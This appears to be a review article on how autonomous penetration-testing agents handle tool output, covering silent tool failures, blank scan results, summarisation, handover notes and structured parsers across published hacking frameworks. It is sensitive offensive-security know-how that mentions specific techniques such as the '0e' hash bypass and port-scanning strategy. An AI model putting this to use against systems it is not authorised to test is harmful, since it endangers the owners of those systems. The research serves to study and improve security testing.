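| The test ran and found nothing | Usually zero | Empty | Normal | The same test finds a flaw known to exist elsewhere |
| The tool crashed | Usually not zero | Often a message | Often short | The tool also fails on a trivial task |
| The tool failed and the command discarded its error output | Often not zero | Empty | Often short | The same command with errors visible |
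| The target dropped the traffic | Often zero | Often empty | Often long | No reply from a port on the same host that answered earlier |
| The login had expired | Usually zero | Empty | Normal | A page for logged-in users no longer opens |
| The command timed out | None, or one set by the harness | Possibly incomplete | Equal to the time limit | The command finishes with a longer limit |
| The program is waiting for input | None yet | Possibly a question | Grows until the time limit | The last text printed is a question |

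In the known-positive check in the first row, the agent runs the same test on something that should produce a hit. If the test can't find the flaw in a copy of the service known to have it, a blank result from the real target means little. But testing a copy in the lab can't reveal a firewall in front of the real host. For scans that firewalls may have blocked, Huang and colleagues suggest alternatives such as skipping the initial check of whether the host is up.

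Exit codes don't reliably show whether a command worked. When a shell command passes one program's output to another, the exit code normally comes from the last program. If the agent sends a scanner's output through a program that keeps only the last 20 lines, the scanner can crash and the harness will still receive a zero, the code for success. A non-zero code doesn't prove failure either. *Beyond F1* (2026), which evaluates security scanners for AI model files, counts valid detections even when the scanner exits with a non-zero code.

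The agent gets these signals only if the harness returns them. Microsoft's format and the small Rust harness include the exit code. But according to Peng and colleagues, most hacking frameworks monitor only a command's normal output, so an agent could receive the same blank observation for all seven causes.

### VulnBot and the unanswered question

In challenge 014 of the survey by Peng and colleagues, VulnBot tried to install a program called phpggc, but restrictions in the environment prevented it. VulnBot didn't check whether the installation had worked before running a prepared command that needed the program. The system returned a "command not found" error and displayed a prompt offering to install it. VulnBot could not detect that the system was waiting for input, so the run hung. The researchers saw similar cases with CyberStrike.

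VulnBot allows each remote command up to 120 seconds, so each such block could delay the next command by two minutes. Five blocks could take ten minutes, more than four times CTFSOLVER's average for solving an easy challenge. VulnBot averaged 57 minutes on the easy challenges it solved. How much of that time was due to blocking is unknown, because the survey doesn't count the blocks and VulnBot also lost time opening a new connection for each execution.

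Before designing VulnBot, Kong and colleagues classified 203 failures. They attributed 40 to failed tools, 39 to wrong command parameters and 11 to deadlocks, which together make up 44 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for misinterpreted output. They therefore had a model judge whether each task had succeeded and mark failed tasks for another attempt. This didn't prevent the block in challenge 014, possibly because one model call can produce several commands, so VulnBot may run a command before the model receives the result of an earlier one that failed.

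When a command hangs waiting for input, a harness that returns partial output at the time limit, as OpenAI advises, would at least show the model the program's request. The harness could also close the command's input from the start. Most programs that need input would then stop with an error the model can read.

A shorter time limit would make each block cheaper, but it would also interrupt slow scans that were still working. Noumi and colleagues give a formula for tools that usually finish quickly but occasionally run for a very long time. The best limit is

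αv / c

where v is the value of a finished result, c is the cost of each second of waiting, and α describes how quickly longer running times become rarer. After t seconds, such a tool has a chance of roughly α/t of finishing in the next second, so waiting is worthwhile while αv/t is greater than c. If α is 0.5, a result is worth $2 and a second costs half a cent, the limit should be 200 seconds. The formula doesn't apply to a program that is waiting for an answer, because it will never finish unless somebody replies.

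### When success looks like an error

Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *PenTest2.0*, gave GPT-4o mini an ordinary account on a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and ten turns to gain root access (full control). They tried seven configurations with different prompting aids. The model gained root access in all seven, but the harness detected this in only four, each of which finished within two turns. In the other three, the model repeatedly proposed commands that opened an interactive root shell, and the harness couldn't read what happened inside it, so the runs continued to the ten-turn limit.

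In one of these runs, the first four commands all returned "[SSH Error]", a message about the remote connection. The model then proposed one of the four again in every turn from the sixth to the tenth, although its prompt forbade repeating a faulty command unchanged. The harness skipped the duplicates, but this gave the model no new information. The model may have stayed stuck because its prompt barely changed between turns. In a run with the same configuration, the prompt had exactly 2,260 tokens in each of the last four turns.

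In another configuration, after the model had received the same error once, a human helped by suggesting a command that prints the current user's identity instead of opening a shell. The harness could read the output and ended the run at the second turn. Al-Sinani and Mitchell had already told the model to supply a non-interactive version of each command, because interactive ones had caused hangs during development, but the model didn't always comply. A message explaining that the command had opened an unreadable session might have helped more than a generic connection error.

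GPT-4o mini is now obsolete, and newer models seem less likely to repeat a command exactly. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on simulated tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Four-fifths of the trials were set up to include one fault. After a fault, the agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 per cent of trials, depending on the kind of fault, but with identical arguments in less than 2 per cent. Changing the arguments makes sense after a syntax error, but it won't help a hacking agent whose login has expired.

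### How much should a blank result change the odds?

Suppose the agent puts the chance that the outdated service has the flaw at 30 per cent. Its test finds 90 per cent of flaws and never raises a false alarm. Among 400 such services, 120 would have the flaw. If the tool always ran, it would find 108 of these and return a blank result for the other 12, as well as for the 280 services without the flaw. The chance of a flaw after a blank result would therefore be 12 in 292, or about 4 per cent.

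If the tool silently fails a quarter of the time, whether or not the service has the flaw, it never tests 30 of the 120 flawed services and misses 9 of the remaining 90. The blank results now include 39 flawed services and the same 280 sound ones, so the chance that a service with a blank result has the flaw is 39 in 319, or about 12 per cent.

The general formula is

pb / (pb + 1 − p), with b = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

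where p is the chance of a flaw before the test, d is the share of flaws the test finds when it runs, s is the share of silent failures, and b is the chance that a flawed service produces a blank result. An agent that abandons leads below 10 per cent should keep this one. If it assumes that the tool always runs, it will calculate 4 per cent and move on, and it will do the same with all 39 flawed services.

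How much it helps to run the test again depends on why the tool fails silently. If silent failures occur independently, a second blank result lowers the chance from 12 to about 4 per cent. If they have a lasting cause, such as an expired login, the chance falls only to about 10 per cent, even if the test's ordinary misses are independent. A known-positive check is more useful if it succeeds whenever the tool works and fails whenever it doesn't. If the check succeeds immediately after the first blank result, under the same conditions, the chance is 4 per cent. If it fails, the chance returns to 30 per cent, because the agent has learned nothing about the service.

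### Do agents notice silent errors?

Kraishan compared explicit errors with silent ones. The explicit errors were timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters, each with an error message. For the silent errors, the harness changed a correct result into a plausible wrong one, for example by altering a number or dropping an item from a list. Another model read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

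The agents reported a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with explicit errors and 58.8 per cent of trials with silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of cases where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections may have been general suspicion. Models with an extended reasoning phase noticed errors 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well.

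These rates may be too optimistic for empty scan results. An agent can sometimes recognise a wrong number because it conflicts with something it saw earlier, such as a fuel level greater than the tank's capacity. An empty result from a vulnerability test seldom conflicts with anything. The experiment hardly tested this case. The correct result was empty in only 2 of the 374 trials with silent errors, and in those two the harness returned a placeholder.

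Agents also have to correct an error after noticing it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same partly completed e-commerce tasks, with either a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure at the same point. The plausible wrong values, or silent errors, roughly halved the success rate and were consistently harder to handle than explicit failures. Some agents missed the error, some suspected it but didn't request the value again, and others obtained the correct value but didn't use it in their answer. A "State Checker" made agents notice errors and request values again more often, but improved final success only slightly.

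### What prompts and checks changed

Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly whether each tool result was as expected. In 480 trials with two Claude models, detection of silent errors hardly changed, from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested stronger measures in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They first examined 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs request data) and found at least one kind of silent failure in 11. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count for all the data, which in one case was 691 times too large. Silent failures are therefore common across services, but these results don't show how often an individual request fails.

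In the main experiment, agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions. The researchers introduced faults that produced wrong counts that looked normal. They also built a harness that tests each count with extra queries. For example, if 120 records meet condition A, the number that meet both A and B plus the number that meet A but not B should equal 120. If the service ignores the conditions on B, it returns 120 for both queries, and the total of 240 exposes the fault.

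The table shows the share of wrong answers when these faults were present.

| What the harness did | Seven open models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withheld the failed result | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

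With a checklist in the prompt but no extra queries, the open models were wrong 72.3 per cent of the time. Warnings lowered their stated confidence from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the models usually gave the number anyway. Sol responded well to a warning alone, while Terra and Luna were still often wrong when they were also allowed not to answer. Withholding the result was the only measure that worked for every model.

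The harness prevented wrong answers mostly by giving no answer, so the open models' correct answers on faulty tasks fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent. The low error rates apply only to faults that the extra queries could detect. In a test of the harness alone on six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent.

Automatically sending every request twice left the open models wrong 74.4 per cent of the time, because the faults persisted. On another benchmark's one-time faults, it succeeded 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for the new harness. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) separates one-time from repeated errors because an ordinary retry after a one-time error can return clean data even if the agent suspected nothing. However, Dip and colleagues found that retrying repeated actions such as bookings and payments 2.36 times per run, and a hacking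 agent that repeats login attempts could lock an account.

Security tools rarely produce totals that a harness can check so exactly, but another test by Dip and colleagues would be easy to adapt. It changes a filter's value and checks whether the result changes, which exposed 26 of 28 ignored filters. Similarly, a hacking agent could request a page it knows exists and one with an invented name. If its tool reports the same result for both, a blank result for another page is not evidence that the page is missing. Deng and colleagues specify the expected effects of a command for each of their 38 tools, which also gives a harness something to check besides the output.

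If a check fails, the harness still has to record the outcome. *Beyond F1* keeps "clean" separate from incomplete scans, scanner errors and files that a scanner doesn't claim to cover. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) likewise recommends keeping "not analyzed" separate from "clean" in systems that search code for flaws. Noumi and colleagues warn that counting outcomes nobody could evaluate as failed attacks biases every later figure. For example, if 25 of 100 tests never ran properly and 15 of the other 75 found a flaw, the rate among tests that ran is 20 per cent. Counting the 25 as negative results would lower the figure to 15 per cent and make the network look safer than the evidence supports.

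## Do summaries written by a model help, and what do they leave out?

Even if a harness correctly records a scan as incomplete, a model may later summarise that record as "no vulnerabilities found". A summariser can choose text by its meaning, which truncation can't do, so it could keep line 1,012 of the invented 40-host scan and drop the other 1,999. Summaries can save a great many tokens, but there is much less evidence that they help agents succeed. In the largest experiment on the question, which was in programming, hiding old outputs worked about as well as summarising them.

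Reading the scan once and keeping a 500-token summary for a run of 165 requests would take about 113,000 tokens instead of almost five million. But 500 tokens for 40 hosts is only 12 or 13 tokens each, barely enough for an address and one service, so the summariser has to leave out nearly everything else. It will keep line 1,012 only if it recognises the line as the exception, and it has the same problem with dilution because it reads the same 2,000 lines the agent would have read. The summariser also usually gets only one chance, whereas an agent with the full scan in its context might notice the line later.

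### Condensing each output

The first version of PentestGPT, from 2023, had a parsing module that shortened text before passing it on. The user labelled each text as an instruction, security-tool output, raw web content or source code, and the module applied a prompt written for that category. Deng and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of feeding long outputs to the model and help users who couldn't pick out the important details. They used a model to shorten the text because writing fixed rules for so many kinds of text would have taken too much engineering work.

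Deng and colleagues then switched off one module at a time, with GPT-4 as the model. Without the parsing module, PentestGPT completed only slightly fewer targets and sub-tasks. Without the planning module, it completed 53.6 per cent as many sub-tasks as the full system. They say removing the parsing module had little effect because most outputs fitted into GPT-4's 32,000-token window and the planning module kept track of the whole test. Summarising therefore added little even when small context windows made the case for it strongest. The result is too old to show whether a summariser would help a current agent.

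*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate summariser for incident analysis, in which defenders work out what happened during a suspected attack. The benchmark has 229 questions across 25 scenarios. The agent uses defenders' tools such as tshark, which prints records of network traffic, and Volatility, which examines copies of a computer's memory. Long output is a problem here too, because context limits prevented GPT-4o from completing 11 scenarios and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from completing seven.

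After each command, the summarising model receives the command, its output, the scenario, the question the agent is currently working on and the agent's latest reasoning. If the output exceeds a limit, such as 64,000 tokens, the harness splits it into segments. The model summarises the first segment, then writes a new summary from that summary and the second segment, and repeats this until the last segment. In one example, the harness split tshark's output into five segments, and the output showed one machine repeatedly trying to connect to another on different ports.

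Summarizing output one segment at a time can handle output larger than the context window, like the fuzzing result in challenge 088, but it can miss a pattern spread across segments. Suppose one address tries 20 ports, four in each of five segments. Four failed connections may look like ordinary traffic, so the first summary leaves them out. If the same happens with every later segment, no summary mentions a port scan.

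An incident-analysis agent works from a saved file, so it can often recover a missing detail by running tshark on the file again. A hacking agent that repeats a scan may get a different result, and the extra traffic may alert the target's defenders.

### Rewriting one summary at every step

HackSynth, the 2024 agent that limited each output to a few hundred characters, keeps a rolling summary of the run. After every command, the summariser writes a new summary from the previous one and the new output. Only this summary goes to the planner. Muzsai and colleagues chose this design so that the planner wouldn't need a context window large enough for every command and its output.

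A finding has to survive every later rewrite. If its chance of surviving one rewrite is p, its chance of surviving n of them is

pⁿ

If a finding has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite (p = 0.98), one from the first of HackSynth's 20 steps has a 68 per cent chance of reaching the final summary, after 19 rewrites. If p is 0.95, the chance is 38 per cent. In practice, the losses are not independent. A summariser may keep an obvious password every time and drop an odd version number in the first rewrite. But even a small error rate can matter in a long run. Over 165 rewrites, a finding with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each one would still be lost about 15 per cent of the time.

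A rewrite can also change an old fact without removing it. The first PentestGPT guarded against this in its planning module, which kept the state of the test as a tree of tasks. After each update, the system checked that the model had changed only the lowest-level entries, and returned the tree for correction if not. A harness can't easily make this check on a prose summary, because any sentence may have changed for a good reason.

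### Compressing the history at a threshold

Other harnesses leave the history alone until it reaches a certain size. PentestGPT v2, the 2026 system by Deng and colleagues, starts summarising less relevant material as the context approaches 40 per cent of the window. Above 70 per cent, it removes older steps but keeps findings. It also writes a summary when it switches from one line of attack to another, recording the status, findings, estimated difficulty and suggested next steps. It can return to an abandoned line of attack if it later finds a password that might help.

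Deng and colleagues regard the first PentestGPT's summaries as a workaround for small context windows, but they still use summaries in the new version to limit dilution. Their experiment doesn't show how much the summaries help, because it added them at the same time as the database of hosts, services and passwords. Either could have produced the improvement.

The table compares several thresholds. CHAP is the handover system that Vangeli and colleagues tested, and the SickHackShark and H-Pentest settings come from Peng and colleagues.

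| System | When it compresses | What it keeps | Would the 30,000-token scan trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Pentest | Above 6,400 tokens | A summary and the latest four messages | Yes |
| CHAP | Above 30,000 tokens, or when the agent chooses | Handover notes for a fresh agent | Yes, once the instructions are added |
| SickHackShark | At 50,000 tokens, and more severely at 100,000 | Key notes and pending tasks, then little more than task assignments | Not by itself |
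| PentestGPT v2 | At about 40% and 70% of the window | Recorded facts, the current line of attack and summaries of others | Not by itself in a 200,000-token window |

Peng and colleagues favour compressing an agent's history at a fairly high threshold, but before its context window is almost full. They say that Claude Code and Kimi CLI do this, and report that frameworks built on them usually compressed their history only on hard challenges. Vangeli and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation from late 2025, put Claude Code's threshold at about 95 per cent, when the window is almost full. The two papers may describe different versions of Claude Code.

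### Four errors in a summary of the scan

In these invented examples, the agent sees only the summary.

| Error | What the scan contains | What the summary contains | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | An outdated service on host 21 | "40 hosts, all with current services" | Report that the network is secure |
| Merging | An old version of a program on host 21 and a current one on host 12 | "Hosts 12 and 21 run the old version" | Test host 12, fail and abandon both |
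| A guess becomes a fact | A possible old version on host 30, marked as uncertain | "Host 30 runs an old version" | Spend its budget on host 30 |
| Early loss | An unusual website name in the entry for host 5 | Nothing about the name | Fail later, when the service on host 21 responds only to that name |

Peng and colleagues found a case where Tinyctfer, a framework built on Claude Code, left out useful detail. In challenge 004, the agent tested inputs through Python scripts, and the record of one failed test was just "Payload 8: BLOCKED". The website's reply had shown what it didn't allow, which would have helped the agent choose its next input. The survey's plain Claude Code baseline sent its requests directly from a terminal and kept the full replies. It solved the challenge at least once, while Tinyctfer failed both times. The scripts also made each test slower and more error-prone, so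 the missing detail may not have been the only cause of Tinyctfer's failures.

Cruiser, another framework in the survey, loses information because it checks for important findings only every six rounds. At each check, a model reads the current message and writes any important findings to a shared file, but it doesn't review the five rounds since the last check. A finding that appears in only one message, at a random point, therefore has about a one-in-six chance of being reviewed.

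A summary can merge attempts as well as hosts. Suppose a login to host 21 fails because the password is wrong, and another with a different password fails because the connection times out. If the summary reports only that logins to host 21 failed, the agent can't tell that the second password is still worth trying. Similar information was lost in a framework called sub-agent, where the executing agent returned too little information to the planner after a failed task, and the planner could then propose almost the same task again.

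A summary can present a guess as fact if the model drops a word such as "possibly" or the question mark after a version number. In one Tinyctfer run, rereading its own notes led the agent to keep trying one type of attack and waste many tokens. The survey doesn't quote the notes, so it's unclear whether they overstated the evidence or just drew attention to the wrong lead.

PentestGPT v2 gives findings a confidence score. A software version that matches a known vulnerability scores 0.5, a confirmed vulnerability with a public exploit scores 0.8, and a working login scores 1.0. If these scores stay attached to the findings, a later summary is less likely to present a possible weakness as a confirmed one.

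### How H-Pentest lost early clues

H-Pentest is the clearest documented case of a harness that summarised too soon. When its history exceeds 6,400 tokens, it keeps the latest four messages and has a model summarise the earlier dialogue. One passage in the survey calls this truncation, but the detailed account of the framework describes a summary.

If the 40-host scan arrived as one message, H-Pentest's agent would see it in full at first. With two messages per turn, the scan would drop out of the latest four messages after about two more turns, leaving only the summary. The agent would have little time to investigate even one host before then.

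Peng and colleagues explain that important evidence is often a "weak signal" in the middle of a test, before the agent has checked or used it. A summariser at that stage has no basis for keeping it over other details. They attribute part of H-Pentest's decline on harder challenges to early compression. H-Pentest earned 24 of 36 points on easy challenges, 24 of 54 on medium ones and none of the 40 on hard ones.

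The scores alone are weak evidence for this explanation. Newmapta, a framework with a different memory system, scored 30 points on easy challenges and matched H-Pentest on medium and hard ones, so its scores fell more steeply than H-Pentest's. H-Pentest also had three planning agents that sometimes gave conflicting advice, which may have lowered its scores. Stronger evidence comes from the logs, where the researchers saw H-Pentest lose key information.

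H-Pentest has a second stage of compression for histories above 96,000 tokens, although the first stage should make histories that long rare. The second stage keeps the latest five messages and scores the others. Messages gain points for being recent or for containing words such as "flag", "vulnerability" or "success", and lose points for containing "failure" or "error". The harness sorts the messages by score before a model summarises them.

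Keyword scoring would work badly on the invented scan. Line 1,012 contains a port, a service and a version number, but none of the favoured words. One harmless "error" elsewhere in the scan would lower the score of the whole message. A made-up flag would gain points. Sorting by score also puts events out of order, so the summariser may not know whether a login failed before or after the agent found a new password.

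An accurate summary can leave out a small detail that an agent needs later. In Deng and colleagues' tests on a practice machine called Falafel, the agent had to get past a login page after extracting a hash, a scrambled form of the administrator's password. The first PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to recover the password and never reconsidered the hash's format, which Deng and colleagues attribute to its degraded context. After repeated failures, PentestGPT v2 looked for alternatives and found that the website could treat a hash starting with "0e" as a number. "Recovered the administrator's password hash" would have been an accurate summary of the earlier step, but it would have omitted the "0e" needed to get past the login page.

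### Handover notes

CHAP condenses the history only when one agent hands over to another, so within a session the agent sees the raw output. At the handover, a separate model call writes a note about the session, and a fresh agent starts with the original instructions and all the notes so far. Each note covers the current level of access, known machines and services, open sessions, successful and failed attempts, and anything still to explore.

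The notes accumulate, and the prompt tells the model not to repeat earlier ones. The model therefore has to preserve a finding in only one summary, however many handovers follow, whereas HackSynth's design could rewrite it 19 times. But a mistake in an early note also stays in every later context unless a later note corrects it.

In one run, the first agent handed over after 61 turns, and its successor submitted the flag on turn 98. In its handover note, the first agent recorded the target's exact software version, how to run a script that worked, and which files it had failed to find. It also copied a string from a file named "flag.txt" and noted that the string wasn't in the expected format. The second agent could therefore judge the string for itself, which it couldn't have done if the first agent had written only that it found no flag.

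CHAP's successful attempts took about 20 more turns on average than the single-context version's, plausibly because the summaries lost information. Some of the extra turns may instead be due to harder targets, since the two versions didn't solve exactly the same ones. The averages also cover only eight successful attempts for CHAP and six for the single-context version.

The automatic threshold triggered 38 of the 53 handovers. It was set at only 7.5 per cent of the model's 400,000-token window, and Vangeli and colleagues acknowledge that some handovers may have come too early. They didn't compare CHAP with an ordinary summariser, so the results don't show whether its detailed notes are better than a general summary.

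### Summaries or hidden outputs?

Few experiments isolate the effect of summarising on hacking agents. Besides the 2023 test of PentestGPT's parsing module, Peng and colleagues cite a comparison from EnIGMA, in which an overly simple summariser reduced the success rate by 2.6 per cent. They don't say whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the original rate. Either way, a drop this small could easily be due to chance unless the sample was large.

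The best comparison comes from coding agents. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of handling an agent's history on 500 tasks that involved fixing real software. The first kept everything. The second replaced every tool output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder but kept all the agent's reasoning and commands. The third used a model to summarise 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged.

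| Model | Full history | Old outputs hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

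The percentages are the share of tasks solved, and the dollar amounts are the average cost of an attempt. In the first four rows, summaries and hidden outputs differ by no more than one percentage point, well within the margin of error of about four points. Both usually cut costs by about half. In the last row, however, both methods solved significantly fewer tasks than the full history, and summaries did five points worse than hidden outputs. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that shortening the history saves money without significantly reducing performance overall, but this was not true in every case.

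Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took an average of 52 turns with summaries, 44 with hidden outputs and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop, though they didn't test this directly. If they're right, a summary could make a failed line of attack look more promising than it is. With Qwen3-32B, hiding outputs lengthened the runs instead.

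Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2 per cent of the cost of an attempt. Each summary covers new text, so caching does little to reduce its cost.

Lindenbauer and colleagues also combined the two methods. They hid old outputs after ten turns, summarised 43 turns at a time, and gave the summariser the original text, including the hidden outputs. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, this cost 7 per cent less than hiding outputs alone and 11 per cent less than summaries alone, and the agent solved slightly more tasks. When they went back to summarising 21 turns at a time, the combination made the agent less cost-efficient.

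The savings should carry over to security work, since tool output takes up much of a hacking agent's context too. In the coding agent, tool output made up about 84 per cent of the tokens in an average turn. Lindenbauer and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for agents with short tool outputs, but hacking tools seldom produce short outputs.

The success rates are less likely to carry over to penetration testing. Recent information is often enough to fix a program, and a coding agent can reopen a file whose contents have disappeared from its context. But a penetration test may depend on a detail from the first scan, and repeating that scan can be slow or conspicuous. The best settings differed even between coding agents. Hiding outputs after ten turns worked well in one harness, but OpenHands performed badly until the researchers raised the limit to 58 turns.

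With a ten-turn limit, the full 40-host scan would stay in the agent's context for ten turns, using about 300,000 tokens. If the agent mentioned host 21's outdated service in its reasoning, that remark would remain after the scan was removed. If it missed the service, it would still have the command and could run the scan again. A summary uses fewer tokens if the harness writes it immediately, but the agent then relies on the summary to include the outdated service.

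### Prompts that limit the damage

A summariser's prompt can reduce some of these errors. CHAP's prompt includes an instruction to save space by "stripping explanation and narrative, not by omitting facts", and it requires exact commands, file paths and identifiers. For the 40-host scan, this would favour a note such as "host 21, port 8081, OldServer 1.2" over "host 21 may have a weak web service". A later agent could use the version number to check whether the service is weak, and the port to distinguish it from others on the same host.

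CHAP's prompt also tells the model to list hosts, ports and passwords that the agent hasn't explored, and to mark them "untried" without speculating. This keeps observations separate from conclusions. For example, the model would write "Port 8081 on host 21: untried" instead of "no weakness found on host 21", which would rule out a service that nobody has tested. The same rule would help with the silent failures described earlier, because the model could report that a test returned nothing without concluding that the target is safe.

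Jajodia and colleagues include the current question in the prompt to help the summariser select which details to keep. The wording of the question can affect the summary. In their original training material, the question was which address was responsible for a port scan, which assumes that a scan took place. They changed it to ask first whether there was any evidence of one. Given the original question, a summariser might name the most suspicious address even if the traffic is harmless.

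Stating the agent's question in the prompt can make early loss worse. If the agent is looking for file servers when it scans the 40 hosts, a good summary would leave out the web service on line 1,012. The prompt could therefore ask for an answer to the current question and a separate list of unusual details, whether or not they relate to it. The list would use more tokens, and the summariser would still have to recognise what is unusual.

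It is unclear how much these instructions help, because Vangeli and colleagues tested CHAP as a whole and not its individual rules. Kraishan's experiment with silent errors gives reason for caution, because telling agents to check each tool result barely changed how often they noticed the errors. A harness can at least check whether the model followed the rule about exact strings, by searching the original output for every address, port and version number in the summary. This would catch an invented or altered number, but not a real version number assigned to the wrong host or the omission of line 1,012.

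## Do structured parsers and typed tool interfaces solve the problem?

A structured parser is fixed code that turns tool output into named fields. It copies each value from a labelled place in the output, which avoids errors a summariser might make, such as assigning one host's version number to another. It also gives the same result every time and takes very little compute. Parsers work well on the formats they were written for, but they lose any information that has no field. The main experiments on hacking agents don't show how much parsers help on their own.

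### From XML to a small record

Besides JSON, many security tools can write XML, which marks each value with a named tag. Nmap can save a scan this way as well as printing its usual report. Fixed code then reads the file, picks out the fields its developer chose and gives the model a list of short records. In the invented 40-host scan, line 1,012 is `8081/tcp open http OldServer 1.2`. Its record could look like this:

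`{"host": 21, "port": 8081, "protocol": "tcp", "state": "open", "service": "http", "product": "OldServer", "version": "1.2"}`

The record includes the host, so a later cut between two records can't separate the port from its host.

The record has about 120 characters, while the original line has 32. If the parser converted all 2,000 lines this way, the model would receive about 60,000 tokens instead of 30,000. The parser saves tokens by leaving data out. If each host had five open ports and the parser kept only those, the 200 records would take about 6,000 tokens, or fewer than 2,000 if the field names appeared once as column headings.

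Fixed code can do some of the searching too. Nearly all the services in the scan are current and on their usual ports, so a rule that lists combinations of port, service and version found on only one host would put OldServer at or near the top. This would largely solve dilution for this scan. But the rule would fail if all 40 hosts ran OldServer, because it would then be the most common service.

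### "Closed", "filtered" and "not tested"

A schema defines which fields a record has and which values they can hold. A developer might simplify the schema by replacing a port's state with a yes-or-no field called "open".

| What the scan found | Yes-or-no field | Field with four states | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port accepted a connection | Yes | Open | Identify the service |
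| The host replied that nothing was listening | No | Closed | Move on |
| A firewall seems to have blocked the test | No | Filtered | Try from another machine |
| The scan didn't include the port | No | Not tested | Scan it |

The sample scan in Nmap's tutorial found three open, three closed and 994 filtered ports. A host has 65,535 TCP ports, so the scan left 64,535 untested. If the parser filled in the yes-or-no field for every port, it would report 65,532 as not open, although the scan had found only three of them closed.

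A parser that marks every untested port as closed could stop an agent from finding a service. In one test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Code scanned the first 100 ports, then 1,000, then a list of common ones, and found the vulnerable service only when it widened the range again. With such a parser, the agent would have had no reason to continue.

Other simplifications would hide line 1,012 even though its port is open. Without fields for the product and version, OldServer would look like any other web server. If the code stored versions as ordinary numbers, 1.10 would become 1.1, which is a different release.

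### Typed interfaces for 38 tools

With a typed tool interface, the model fills in named parameters instead of writing a shell command. Fixed code checks the parameters, runs the tool and parses the result. Deng and colleagues built such interfaces for 38 tools in PentestGPT v2, including Nmap, ffuf and LinPEAS. Each interface defines the permitted inputs, the structure of the output, what must be true before the tool runs and what should be true afterwards.

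Some of these tools suit a fixed output format better than others. Netcat, for example, passes on whatever the program at the other end sends, so no fixed set of fields can cover everything it might output.

The researchers started with a basic agent that had a raw shell and added components one at a time, beginning with the tool layer. With GPT-5.2 in its extended-reasoning mode, the tool layer raised completion of the 104 web challenges from 54 to 68 per cent. The agent also compromised nine practice machines instead of eight, but still only two of the five hosts on the Windows network. The gain on the web challenges is much larger than the 2 to 3 points by which results varied between trials, but the extra practice machine could be due to chance.

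This is good evidence for the tool layer as a whole, but parsing is only one part of it. The layer also checks inputs, retrieves tool documentation and attack playbooks, looks up known vulnerabilities, and provides "skills" that combine several tools and switch tools if one fails. Deng and colleagues added all of these at once. Their analysis of 200 failed traces suggests that better commands may have contributed more than better parsing. Missing tools and incorrect syntax accounted for 26 per cent of the failures, and output parsing and gaps in knowledge together accounted for 16 per cent.

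In an earlier test in the same paper, the researchers gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation and usage instructions it had lacked, and its completion rate on the web challenges rose from 27 to 38 per cent. The instructions helped the model write commands but didn't change how the system processed the results, so the gain isn't evidence about parsing. It does show that documentation alone can add 11 points, not far below the 14 points for the whole tool layer. The two tests used different agents, so subtracting one gain from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of parsing.

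The 14 points could also understate the value of parsing. The researchers next added a planner, which raised completion from 68 to 77 per cent. The planner relies on parsed output to judge how strong the evidence is for each line of attack, so some of that gain may depend on the parsers.

### Turning output into facts for a planner

Wang and colleagues' system, CheckMate, relies even more on structured facts. Its planner is a conventional program that keeps a list of facts about the target and works out which actions they allow. In one example, a port scan produces three facts: the target may be running the remote-login program OpenSSH, it may be running the wiki software Confluence, and a web address responds. Each fact makes another action available, such as searching for known attacks on Confluence.

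CheckMate extracts these facts in two ways. Fixed rules handle structured output, such as JSON from a search of Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attack modules. A language model handles the rest. This division is sensible because the fixed rules avoid random variation where the format is known, and the model can still read an unfamiliar web page.

The researchers compared CheckMate with Claude Code on 120 practice targets, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. CheckMate got an interactive shell in 88 per cent of its attempts, and they report that it improved success rates by more than 20 per cent. On 20 targets that both could compromise, CheckMate cost 53 per cent less and took 54 per cent less time.

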